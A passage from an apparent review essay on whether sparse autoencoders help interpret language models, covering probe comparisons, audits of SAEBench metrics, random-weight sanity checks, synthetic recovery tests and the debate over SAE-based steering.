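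A rough calculation shows how much it could help. Suppose one of an SAE's 16,384 latents matches the concept exactly, and each of the others independently has a 50% chance of agreeing with any given label. After *n* labelled examples, the expected number of wrong latents that still agree with every label is 16,384/2ⁿ, which is 16 after 10 examples and about 0.016 after 20. Twenty examples would therefore nearly always be enough to find the right latent. Real latents don't agree with labels independently or half the time, but an SAE with one latent that exactly matches each concept ought to be very useful to someone with 20 labels.

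Kantamneni and colleagues expected an advantage of this kind and chose four difficult conditions in which it should have appeared.

| Condition | What they changed | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from having them available |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples are "yes" | No average gain from having them available |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
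| Covariate shift | Eight test sets that differ from the training data, for example by translation | Often worse than logistic regression |

Under label noise and covariate shift, a single SAE probe was compared with logistic regression alone and still had no advantage. Those results therefore can't be explained by the unfairness of testing five baseline methods against one kind of SAE probe.

The result for scarce data could mean that few of the concepts had a clean latent of their own, or that the ordinary probe also needed very few examples. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, writing that even a basis of the model's true features might give only a mild advantage. So their result is strong evidence against the promise that SAEs beat existing methods at detecting concepts, but weaker evidence against the core assumption.

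The failures under covariate shift are better evidence about the SAEs themselves. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations its AUROC fell to 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. The team also had a language model rank the latents by relevance and dropped those it rated as accidental, which is the kind of pruning Smith and colleagues suggested. This recovered 0.024 and 0.052 of AUROC on two datasets, far less than the probes had lost. The latents with the right meaning were themselves too narrow, which is a fault in the tool that no change to the test would remove.

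### How early gains disappeared

Kantamneni and colleagues also describe several results that first seemed to favour SAEs. An earlier Anthropic report had found that SAE probes slightly outperformed the baseline on one dataset. That report used each latent's highest value on any token in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only its value on the last token. When they adopted the report's pooling method, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

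But the baseline still used only the last token. Anthropic had pooled its baseline like the latents, by taking the highest value of each activation. That works badly for a baseline because a single activation usually has no meaning of its own. Kantamneni and colleagues built a better baseline that learns which tokens to attend to, and the SAEs' share of wins fell to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent improvement had come from giving the SAEs more of the text than the baseline. The remaining wins may be real, but some could be luck, since two methods of similar quality will each win sometimes.

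They saw the same pattern when they used SAEs to look for faults in data. One latent fired on ungrammatical sentences, but its activations often didn't match the labels in CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English. Many of the mismatched sentences were mislabelled. In another dataset, meant for distinguishing human writing from ChatGPT's, a latent with an AUROC of 0.82 fired mostly on punctuation, because the AI-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Both discoveries were useful, but the team later found that they could have reached the same conclusions with logistic regression.

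SAEs did have one advantage in the CoLA study. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three large language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences and took the majority verdict as correct. By that standard, 25% of the original labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the single latent was much more accurate than logistic regression. However, the two had about the same accuracy overall, so the latent must have been somewhat less accurate on the other 75%. A probe trained on bad labels learns to repeat some of them, and the latent avoids this because it was learned without labels. This makes latents useful for checking a dataset's labels, though it doesn't make them better than probes at judging grammar overall.

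### Known and unknown concepts

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that people have been testing SAEs on the wrong kind of task. They accept that SAEs have done poorly at detection, steering and unlearning, where the researcher names a concept at the start and then acts on it. But they argue that SAEs are especially good at finding unknown concepts, which may be familiar ideas that nobody had thought to check. For instance, a researcher may want to know what makes people click on a headline, and the answer may be surprise.

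One of their two main examples is a method for generating hypotheses. It trains an SAE on numerical representations of many texts, selects the latents that predict some outcome, such as clicks, and has a language model describe them. According to Peng and colleagues, this produced more statistically significant hypotheses than competing methods, and human raters found them more helpful. The other example is Anthropic's work on how a model writes rhyming couplets. Using a relative of the SAE, researchers found that a latent for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. Interventions on the model supported the conclusion that it had planned the rhyme.

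A plausible reason for the distinction is that mistakes in the SAE do less harm when a later step can catch them. If a latent misses a third of the headlines that express surprise, a detector built on it will miss them too. But someone looking for hypotheses only needs the latent to suggest the word "surprise". They can then label the headlines directly and check whether surprise predicts clicks, without using the latent again.

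The distinction may not predict results. *Position* applies it to four bodies of work that were already finished, two with negative results and two with positive ones, and other distinctions would separate them equally well. For example, the negative papers set out to evaluate SAEs on many tasks, while the positive ones set out to accomplish something with them. Other methods have also had the most time to improve at tasks involving known concepts, so SAEs may face weaker competition elsewhere. The same five people wrote *Position* and the hypothesis-generation paper, so one of their two main examples isn't an outside test of their argument, though the argument may still be right.

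There are also exceptions on both sides. A simple baseline did as well as the SAE at finding that ChatGPT's texts end in full stops, which is a clear case of discovering an unknown concept. Peng and colleagues, meanwhile, cite increasingly good SAE results on known concepts, including unlearning in image generators and steering with better-chosen latents. Their paper has become more cautious about this. Its 2025 title, under which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) lists it, included the advice to use SAEs for discovery and "not to act on known concepts". The version published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning drops those words.

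To test the distinction, someone could give an SAE and its competitors both kinds of task, while holding fixed the data and the effort spent on baselines. If the distinction is right, the SAE's advantage should be larger when the concept is unknown. The auditing game, run with and without SAEs, could be part of such a test, because the teams did not know what they were looking for. Until the distinction passes such a test, it is a good reason to run discovery experiments but not to expect them to succeed.

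### Would a perfect tool pass?

Researchers who build new SAEs mostly compare them on SAEBench, a standard set of evaluations. It relies on proxy metrics, scores that stand in for a quality nobody can measure directly. Chanin (2026) audited six of these metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He helped build SAEBench, so he had no obvious interest in finding it unreliable.

One of the metrics, *k*-sparse probing, tests the kind of probe that DeepMind used, but limits it to *k* latents. Another, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), starts with a deliberately biased probe. Typically, the probe learns to recognise a profession from examples in which everyone in one profession is male and everyone in the other is female, so it can succeed by detecting gender. The evaluator then switches off the *N* latents most associated with gender and measures how much this improves the probe's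 accuracy on balanced data. A third, Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), trains one probe for each profession, switches off the *N* latents that matter most to one of them, and measures how much more accuracy that probe loses than the others.

The simplest check was to score the same SAE five times with different random seeds, so that any variation was pure noise. From this, Chanin worked out how large a difference between two SAEs has to be before a single run of each can show it. If one run has standard deviation *s*, the difference between two runs has standard deviation *s*√2. Because he had estimated *s* from only five runs, he used the *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom, which gives a 95% threshold of

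$$|\Delta|^{*} = 2.78 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

The threshold was 0.008 on a score of 0.80 for sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets and derives from the work of Kantamneni and colleagues. For TPP with 50 latents, it was 0.083 on a score of 0.094, so a new SAE would have to nearly double that score before anyone could tell from one run that it was better.

Chanin also scored SAEs repeatedly during training. With 500 latents switched off, both SCR and TPP declined as training went on. At SCR's standard setting of 10 latents, the score declined for two of the four SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Over a run of 1.5 billion tokens, these declines add up to more than the noise he had measured. He concluded that the metrics were faulty because they ranked less trained SAEs above more trained ones.

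That conclusion assumes that training improves an SAE in the sense that matters. But training only has to lower the loss, and if it made some latents worse along the way, a good metric should decline. So the falling scores are a reason for caution about SCR and TPP, but we can't tell from them alone whether the metric or the training is at fault.

A test with known answers avoids this problem. Chanin used a synthetic model, which produces artificial activations by adding up directions from a list of 16,384 features. Some features occur more often than others, and many form trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is. He trained 35 SAEs on the activations, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, each with room for 4,096 features. He could measure each SAE's true quality by pairing its directions with the true ones and averaging the similarity. He also built a perfect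 SAE by hand, which contained exactly the first 4,096 true features and always gave them their exact values.

At its standard setting, SCR scored the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. A plausible reason is that a perfect SAE stores the unwanted attribute in one or two latents, while the metric switches off ten. The other eight or nine deletions damage something else. An SAE that smears the attribute over ten latents would lose less. This would also explain why SCR got worse with larger *N*. With 500 latents switched off, the rank correlation between SCR and true quality was −0.64, so the better SAEs tended to score lower. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two orderings agree completely, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.)

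SCR was somewhat informative at its standard setting, where its correlation with true quality among the trained SAEs was +0.65. But the correlation ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed the statistics of the synthetic model. Part of that range is probably noise, because each variant had only five trained SAEs, and a rank correlation of five items has a standard error of about 0.5 when there is no relationship. TPP's correlation at its standard setting was −0.03.

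Sparse probing did much better. Its correlation with true quality was between +0.49 and +0.76 for single features, depending on *k*, and reached +0.87 for combinations of features such as "A or B". A perfect SAE would pass this test, but many imperfect ones would too. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, although the SAEs' true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

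Small improvements in SAEs are hard to detect. When Chanin compared four closely related designs, training each from three different seeds, only 7 of 34 scores separated the designs better than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, a different design ranked first with each seed. Researchers could make steady progress without noticing, or report progress that was only luck. A lack of improvement on most SAEBench metrics is therefore poor evidence that SAEs have stopped improving.

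### Would a useless tool fail?

A high score is informative only if a bad tool would have scored lower. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by training SAEs with some of their parts fixed at random values. In the Frozen Decoder version, the directions in the dictionary were random and never changed. In the Frozen Encoder version, the weights that determine which inputs activate each latent were random, and only the thresholds and the decoder could learn. In the Soft-Frozen Decoder version, the directions could move a little, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

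The handicapped SAEs did surprisingly well. Compared with a fully trained SAE, the best of them scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The interpretability score comes from the same kind of describe-and-predict test that Anthropic used to compare latents with neurons. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others.

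Korznikov and colleagues picked the best handicapped version separately for each score, and no single version matched the trained SAE on all of them. Their results for one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B show this:

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
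| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. If training made no difference, we would expect only one or two such results in each set of 30. So training helps, though less than most people would have guessed.

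It is also doubtful that the Soft-Frozen Decoder is a useless tool. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true feature lying within the range of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and infer that this version can't be learning meaningful directions. But a latent can learn part of a direction. Let **u** be a latent's random starting direction and **v** any direction perpendicular to it. The vector

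$$\mathbf{w} = 0.8\,\mathbf{u} + 0.6\,\mathbf{v}$$

has length 1 and a cosine similarity of exactly 0.8 with **u**, so the rule allows it. Its similarity with **v** is 0.6. In the 2,304 dimensions of this model, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, which makes 0.6 a great deal of alignment. A true feature will be almost perpendicular to the starting direction, so a Soft-Frozen latent can move a long way towards it. When the team raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, the causal-editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and with completely frozen directions it was 0.55. Causal editing therefore does respond to what an SAE has learned.

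The results for interpretability and sparse probing are harder to dismiss. Half of each frozen version is still trained, but using random directions lowered both scores surprisingly little. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the probing result is partly due to the number of latents, because with 73,728 of them, some will match almost any concept by chance.

Chanin used a stricter control. He took a published SAE for Gemma 2 2B, replaced all its weights with random ones, and adjusted the threshold so that about as many latents fired as before. In another version, he kept the weights but shuffled the decoder, so each latent still fired at the right time but had the wrong direction.

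| Metric | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing (disentanglement) | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |

The fully random SAE did worse than the original on all six metrics, so a useless tool does fail these tests, but it still scores well on sparse probing. Random guessing gives 0.5 on that metric. The original SAE scores 0.858, which is 0.358 above chance, and the random SAE scores 0.744, which is 0.244 above chance. About two thirds of the original's margin over chance therefore requires no learned features. The information comes from the language model's activations, and even a random reading of them preserves some of it. A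 sparse-probing score of 0.75 reported without this comparison could come from a random SAE.

Shuffling the decoder did not change the two probing metrics or the interpretability score, because they depend only on when latents fire. A latent can therefore have an excellent description and still be useless for steering, which uses its direction. SCR and TPP, the two metrics that did worst in the rest of the audit, dropped when the decoder was shuffled, although TPP's drop was only about one and a half times its noise. A metric can therefore help detect a particular fault even if it is useless for ranking SAEs.

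Another control is to train SAEs on language models whose weights are still random, as Heap, Lawson, Farnik and Aitchison (2025) did in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. According to Korznikov and colleagues' summary, the SAEs found features even though the models had learned nothing. A random network still transforms different words into different activations, so a latent can fire consistently on a word or a group of similar texts. An interpretable latent may therefore reflect regularities in the input text rather than anything the model learned.

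The control does not show that SAEs trained on real models find only such regularities. To learn what comes from the model, one has to compare the two sets of latents and see, for example, whether the real model has latents for abstract concepts while the random one has latents only for particular words. An average interpretability score can hide this difference because it counts a latent for the word "the" as much as a latent for deception.

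### What follows from a bad metric

A low score on a metric is weak evidence that an SAE is bad if a perfect SAE can also score badly, and a high score is weak evidence that it is good if a useless one can also score well. How weak depends on how often each kind of SAE gets that score. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 90% of SAEs that have found real features would score at least 0.87 for interpretability, and that 80% of those that haven't would too. Reaching 0.87 then multiplies the odds that an SAE has found real features by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1.

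These audits therefore weaken some of the evidence for SAEs as well as some of the evidence against them. Much of the early enthusiasm came from how readable the latents were. Latents still compare well with neurons in readability, which matters to anyone choosing what to inspect. But half-random SAEs are almost as readable, and SAEs find features even in models that have learned nothing, so readability is much weaker evidence that SAEs find a model's true units than it seemed in 2023.

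The audits give little reason to discount the results in which linear probes outperformed SAEs. DeepMind and Kantamneni and colleagues measured how well each method identified labelled examples it had not seen, rather than using SCR or TPP. The ordinary probes succeeded, so the tasks were possible. Moreover, the metric Chanin found most reliable was derived from the datasets on which SAEs lost to logistic regression.

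Even that doesn't prove that the comparison with logistic regression was fair. Chanin tested whether sparse probing ranks SAEs correctly, and a metric can do that while putting them all at the same disadvantage. Even a perfect dictionary might help only slightly with this task. To find out, someone could use the synthetic model to give the perfect SAE and an ordinary probe the same 20 labelled examples and see which does better. If the perfect SAE wins easily, then real SAEs lose because of their own faults or because real models lack such features. If it barely wins, no SAE could have helped much with the task. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest a similar experiment on models trained to play board games, whose true features are better understood.

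### When "the test was wrong" is an excuse

People can find some fault in any test, so their complaints need checking too. It is a bad sign when someone rejects a test without naming a better one. Chanin rejected two metrics, but he also identified the one that had done best and explained that it uses far more datasets and tunes its probes more carefully. Korznikov and colleagues ask anyone who claims that a new SAE finds meaningful features to train the three frozen versions alongside it, score them all on the same metrics with several seeds, and report the gap for each metric. Peng and colleagues name many tasks they think SAEs should be good at, so others can start testing their claim. Someone who says only that detecting harmful intent was the wrong task has not named any result that could change their mind.

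Finding fault only with the tests the tool lost is also a bad sign. A person who dismisses the 113 datasets because too much effort went into the baselines should ask how much went into them in the studies where SAEs won. A person who thinks SCR is an unfair test of SAEs should stop citing high SCR scores. Likewise, critics who use the frozen SAEs to dismiss every good interpretability score should also admit that trained SAEs were significantly better in most of the probing and editing comparisons. The easiest way to hold both sides to the same standard is to have them approve the task, the baselines and the controls before anyone has seen a score.

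## Find out whether the tool is still immature

When a tool fails a fair test, its supporters often reply that it is an early version. This implies that the tool has particular faults, which researchers can look for. They can run the tool on artificial data for which the core assumption is true, replace its parts one at a time to find the weak one, and check whether newer versions have been more useful than older ones.

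### Running the tool where the assumption is true

SAEs are based on the assumption that each of a model's activations is the sum of a few directions from a fixed list. Nobody knows how far this is true of real language models, but researchers can make artificial activations this way and test whether an SAE finds the directions they used. If it doesn't, and those directions can be recovered from the data, the problem must be in the SAE or its training.

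Korznikov and colleagues ran this test alongside their experiments with frozen SAEs. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents, about 20 of them active at a time, so the SAEs had the right size and sparsity, which nobody can ensure for a real model.

They compared four designs, which differ mainly in how they keep most latents at zero. TopK keeps the *k* largest latents on each input. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE is trained to reconstruct the activations from its first few latents alone and from progressively larger groups, which tends to put general concepts first.

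| | All features equally frequent | Realistic spread of frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% of features recovered | 43% recovered |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none recovered | 7–9% recovered |
| Variance explained by those three | About 67% | About 71% |

With equal frequencies, only 3 of the 3,200 planted directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent. TopK succeeded on the same data, so the other three designs failed at a task that was possible. They still explained about two thirds of the variance, so a researcher who didn't know the planted directions might have thought they worked fairly well.

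In the realistic setting, the most common features occurred in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000, with the rest spread evenly between them on a logarithmic scale. The SAEs found the common features and missed the rest. Training allows this because an SAE can ignore the rarer half of the features and lose almost nothing in reconstruction. By a short calculation, that half accounts for only 0.7% of all feature activations, while the most frequent 9% of features account for almost 60%. TopK's 43% of the features would cover nearly 99% of activations if they were the most frequent ones. Such coverage might be good enough for a general description of a model, but not for someone looking for signs of a rare behaviour.

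This test may be harder than one on a real model. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.1, so when 20 features of strength 1 are active, the interference along an inactive feature's direction has a standard deviation of about 0.1 × √20, or 0.45. By chance, about 40 of the 3,180 inactive features will look at least as strong as a typical active one.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a less crowded synthetic model in *SynthSAEBench*, which Chanin later used in his audit of metrics. Its 16,384 features share 768 dimensions, and about 34 are active at a time. By the same calculation, practically no inactive features would look active.

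They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and treated each latent as a detector for the planted feature it most resembled. They scored the detectors by F1, which is high only if a latent fires on most inputs that contain its feature and few that don't. The best SAE design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88, while logistic regression trained with labels on the same activations averaged 0.974.

Ordinary probes beat SAEs even on data whose features certainly exist. We should therefore expect current SAEs to lose to probes, as DeepMind and Kantamneni and colleagues reported, even if the core assumption is true of language models.

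The poor results might come from the SAEs' width, since 4,096 latents can't represent 16,384 features, and an SAE that is too narrow can lower its loss by mixing several features in one latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this mismatch deliberately, because they think real models also have more features than any SAE has latents, and they want designs that cope with it. The SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues had enough latents, and most of them failed too.

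The two groups disagree about which design is best. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka came last and TopK first. With 100 active latents, the average similarity between planted and learned directions was 0.38 for Matryoshka and 0.83 for TopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who found Matryoshka best, did not include TopK. The groups also used different training settings and measures of recovery, so the ranking is still uncertain.

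It is also unclear whether TopK's success on artificial data carries over to real models. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, TopK SAEs with frozen random parts scored about as well as fully trained ones, and Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's advantage was an artefact of the artificial data. But they also consider these scores unable to show whether an SAE has found real features, so a real advantage in recovery might not show up in them.

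### What a failed control says about the assumption

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck lies in SAE designs and training, "not in the representation hypothesis". That holds for their artificial data, which they built to fit the hypothesis. In a real model, the tool could be faulty and the hypothesis could also be false. The researchers acknowledge that real activations may have features that aren't single directions, and structure that nobody has thought to simulate.

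The control changes how much we can learn from a tool's failure on a real model. Suppose we think the core assumption has a 50% chance of being true. A tool that passed the control might have an 80% chance of succeeding on a real model if the assumption is true and a 10% chance if it is false. If that tool failed on the real model, the chance that the assumption is true would fall from 50% to 18%. A tool that failed the control might have a 15% chance of succeeding if the assumption is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Its failure on the real model would lower the chance that the assumption is true only to 49%.

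Current SAEs are closer to the second case. Their failures on real models are weak evidence against the core assumption, but that is no reason to believe it. Someone who believed it only because they expected SAEs to work no longer has that reason.

### What no better version could recover

A planted feature can also go missing because the activations no longer contain it. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this mathematically. Let **x** be the true values of the features and *W* a matrix with one column for each feature's direction, so that the activations are *W***x**. Their simplified SAE has no biases or sparsity penalty and uses the same directions for encoding and decoding. If the features that share dimensions form opposite pairs or polygons, as they did in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, the true directions minimise the loss.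 The latents are then

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} W \mathbf{x})$$

In one example from Cui and colleagues, three features share two dimensions. The first feature has an axis to itself, and the second and third point in opposite directions along the other axis. If the true values are (0.5, 1.0, 0.8), the activations are (0.5, 0.2), because the second and third features nearly cancel. The SAE's latents are (0.5, 0.2, 0), so the strongest feature has shrunk from 1.0 to 0.2 and the third has vanished, although the SAE has all the right directions and reconstructs the activations perfectly. Cui and colleagues prove that these errors disappear when features are so sparse that two are almost never active together.

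We can therefore recover the directions without recovering the values. An SAE that does this could be ready for steering, which depends mainly on the directions, and still be poor at detection, which depends on the values.

The error in this example is not a sign of immaturity, because feature values of (0.5, 0.2, 0) would produce exactly the same activations, and no tool could tell the two cases apart from those alone. The later layers of the language model would also receive only (0.5, 0.2), so one might doubt that the model "has" the values 1.0 and 0.8 at this point. Cui and colleagues conclude that SAEs should be considered approximation tools because full recovery is impossible at realistic levels of sparsity. But nobody knows how sparse the features of a real model are, and an exact cancellation like this one is an extreme case.

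Other errors come from the encoder. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) point out that a standard encoder computes each latent from one weighted sum of the activations. They prove that when two features overlap, no function of one such sum can give the correct probability, for every input, that a feature is active, because that probability also depends on what the other features already explain.

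For example, suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and only the first is active, with strength 1. The activations are (1, 0), and their dot product with the second direction is 0.8, so the second feature looks active too. A standard encoder can suppress this false signal by raising the threshold for that latent, but it will then miss the feature when it is present at a strength below 0.8. A better version of the tool could remove this fault by working in steps. It can subtract the first feature's contribution, which leaves nothing to encode, so the second latent stays at zero.

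### Replacing one part at a time

How well an SAE works in practice depends on its training data, the encoder and dictionary that do the decomposition, the labeling and selection of latents, and the person or program that acts on the result. To find a weak part, researchers can replace one part at a time while keeping the others fixed. DeepMind did this with the training data, and its extra training on chats closed about half the gap to the dense probe.

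Vafaii and colleagues describe an experiment in which Barin-Pacela and colleagues (2026) kept an SAE's learned dictionary but replaced the encoder with a slower, step-by-step method for working out which entries were active. This did not close the gap in recovering features, so they identified dictionary learning as the bottleneck.

That result does not fully rule out the encoder as a cause. The SAE learned its dictionary using the old encoder, so errors in one may have caused errors in the other. Suppose a tool scores 60, and that a new encoder alone raises the score to 62, a new dictionary alone raises it to 65, and both together raise it to 85. Researchers who replaced only one part at a time would conclude that neither mattered much. When two parts depend on each other, researchers should also replace them together.

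### The dispute over steering

The most instructive replacement so far involves the labels and the choice of latents. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared ways of making two sizes of Gemma 2 bring a given concept into their answers. Prompting, or asking the model to include the concept, worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs were not competitive. They also did poorly at detecting concepts, where the best methods included subtracting the average activations of texts without the concept from those of texts with it.

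In AxBench, a language model judge gives each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero. For example, researchers steered a model towards alcohol and asked it how to say "good evening" in French. It answered correctly, then warned against excessive drinking. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 3/(½ + ½ + 1), or 1.5.

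This kind of steering test evaluates a latent and its label together, so a latent with the wrong label may change the text as it should and still score zero for the concept. Wu and colleagues used existing labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents.

In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen replaced those labels with the tags that users of 11 Stack Exchange forums had given their posts. They measured how often each latent fired in each post and looked for latents whose firing matched a tag. Their matching score penalised false alarms heavily. For a tag on 1% of posts, one false alarm counted about ten times as much as one missed post.

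Latents chosen and labelled in this way came close to the LoRA baseline on several forums. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights. The SAEs remained below prompting, despite the paper's subtitle, which announces that SAEs "can" outperform simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen had also changed much more than the labels:

| Part | Wu and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen | Evidence on its separate effect |
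|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Existing catalogue descriptions | Tags written by forum users | Mixed up with a change to simpler concepts |
| Choice of latents | Latents already in the catalogue | The 50 best matches of latent and tag | Chosen latents steered better than random ones, even with their old labels |
| Topics | No such filter | Only tags with at least 50 posts | Results were sensitive to this threshold |
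| Effect on output | No such filter | Only latents with a high score for influence on the output | Modest gain |
| Steering strength | One for all latents | The best of 20 for each latent | Not part of the ablation |
| Sparsity of the SAE | More latents active | About 10 active at a time | Little effect |

The best evidence concerns how latents are chosen. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. Across three models, this raised steering scores by an average of 52.52% compared with the best earlier selection method. Many latents in an SAE steer badly, so an experiment that doesn't select among them will underestimate how well the good ones steer.

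We can't be sure how much of the rest to credit to the labels. Prompting also improved on the new concepts, probably because "baseball" is easier to write about than a complicated catalogue description. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that the gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed on the concept rating alone, so easier labels can't explain everything. This is reasonable, but a better choice of latents and steering strengths could also have closed the gap. Easier concepts would also have narrowed the gap if prompting was already near the maximum score of 2.

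The comparison with LoRA has the same problem. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from Wu and colleagues, who had measured it on the older concepts. Since prompting did better on the new ones, LoRA might have too. A fair comparison would fix one list of concepts beforehand and run all three methods on it.

A fixed list would also come closer to testing what users need to know, which is whether an SAE has a good latent for the particular concept they want to steer towards. Jørgensen and Hansen took the 50 best matches, which shows that an SAE contains some latents that steer well but doesn't answer that question. This criticism is a milder form of Casper's complaint that Anthropic had demonstrated steering on edits chosen to suit its latents.

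Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their method on layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B and seven of the forums, but it also worked on layer 17 and on the other four forums. They failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with published SAEs for that model, so the method may depend on Gemma or on its SAEs.

The original AxBench result understated what SAEs could do, and part of the shortfall came from immature methods for using the dictionary. Better versions of those methods have not yet beaten prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen doubt that steering will be useful in production, because prompting uses an ability the model was trained for, while steering is, in their words, a form of "controlled damage". They see more promise in research, where steering can confirm that a latent has the effect its label suggests.

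### Tools that work alone but not in use

A tool's results also depend on the person or program using it. *AuditBench* (2026) reports that some tools for examining models work well when researchers test them alone but do not help the AI agent that uses them. A good score for the tool alone therefore doesn't show that it will help an agent, and an agent may score poorly even when the tool is good.

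Such a gap has several possible causes. The agent may misread or ignore the tool's output. The output may be accurate on average but contain so many false leads that following them wastes the agent's time. Or the agent may already be able to find the same information by questioning the model.

Researchers could test whether a tool is still immature by replacing its output with perfect output. For an SAE, they could give the agent a correct, plainly worded description of the one latent that matters. If the agent still fails, improving the SAE won't help until the agent improves. If the agent succeeds with that description but fails with the usual list of a hundred latents, researchers need to select or label the latents better. If the agent succeeds equally well with no tool, it doesn't need the SAE for that task.

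### Do newer versions help with anything?

If a tool is immature, it should become more useful to its users as its builders fix its faults. People usually track this with internal scores, such as reconstruction error and the scores in SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues released in 2025. But an SAE can do well on one score and poorly on another. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, Matryoshka SAEs do well on SAEBench although they reconstruct activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one after another, show the reverse.

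The synthetic data suggest why good reconstruction can be misleading. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the planted features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance but found the features less accurately, because they were exploiting accidental overlaps between features. Reconstruction error alone would have made this look like progress.

A better internal score is useful only if it predicts how well the tool performs in use. Wang and colleagues tested this on 90 SAEs across three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They gave each SAE an automated interpretability score and a steering score from AxBench, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of SAEs both rankings put in the same order.

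The result was a τ of 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If we ignore ties, the rankings agree on a share of pairs equal to (1 + τ)/2, so the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among SAEs of similar sparsity, the average τ was only 0.17, and its confidence interval included zero. That comparison is more relevant to someone building a new design, because it removes gains that come merely from making an SAE sparser.

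When Wang and colleagues kept only the latents with the largest effect on the model's confidence, the association between interpretability and usefulness for steering disappeared. Making these latents easier to interpret would apparently not have made them better for steering.

The low correlations may understate the relationship. Each steering score came from 100 latents, with only five instructions held out for evaluation, and noise in either score weakens a correlation. Picking the strongest latents may also have made the SAEs more alike, which would weaken it further. But anyone who cites better interpretability as evidence of future usefulness has to show that the two are connected, and for steering the connection is weak. Wang and colleagues did not include Matryoshka SAEs, so their study doesn't show whether that design's higher scores help with steering.

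Jørgensen and Hansen found that latents chosen for their match with a tag steer surprisingly well, even without the filter for effect on output. This finding could be compatible with Wang and colleagues' despite the apparent conflict, because they compared average scores of whole SAEs, while Jørgensen and Hansen picked individual latents that matched common topics. An SAE could have a mediocre average and still contain 50 excellent latents.

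The tool is still improving. In October 2026, Vafaii and colleagues presented BeFOND, which replaces the one-pass encoder with a step-by-step method and adjusts learning so that rare features don't lag behind. On Gemma 2 2B, it outperformed the SAEs they tested at sparse probing and at changing one fact without changing others. With 524,000 latents, it matched Google's published SAEs at sparse probing after training on about 6 million tokens, whereas those SAEs were trained on 8 billion. It also kept improving as they enlarged the dictionary, while the other designs levelled off.

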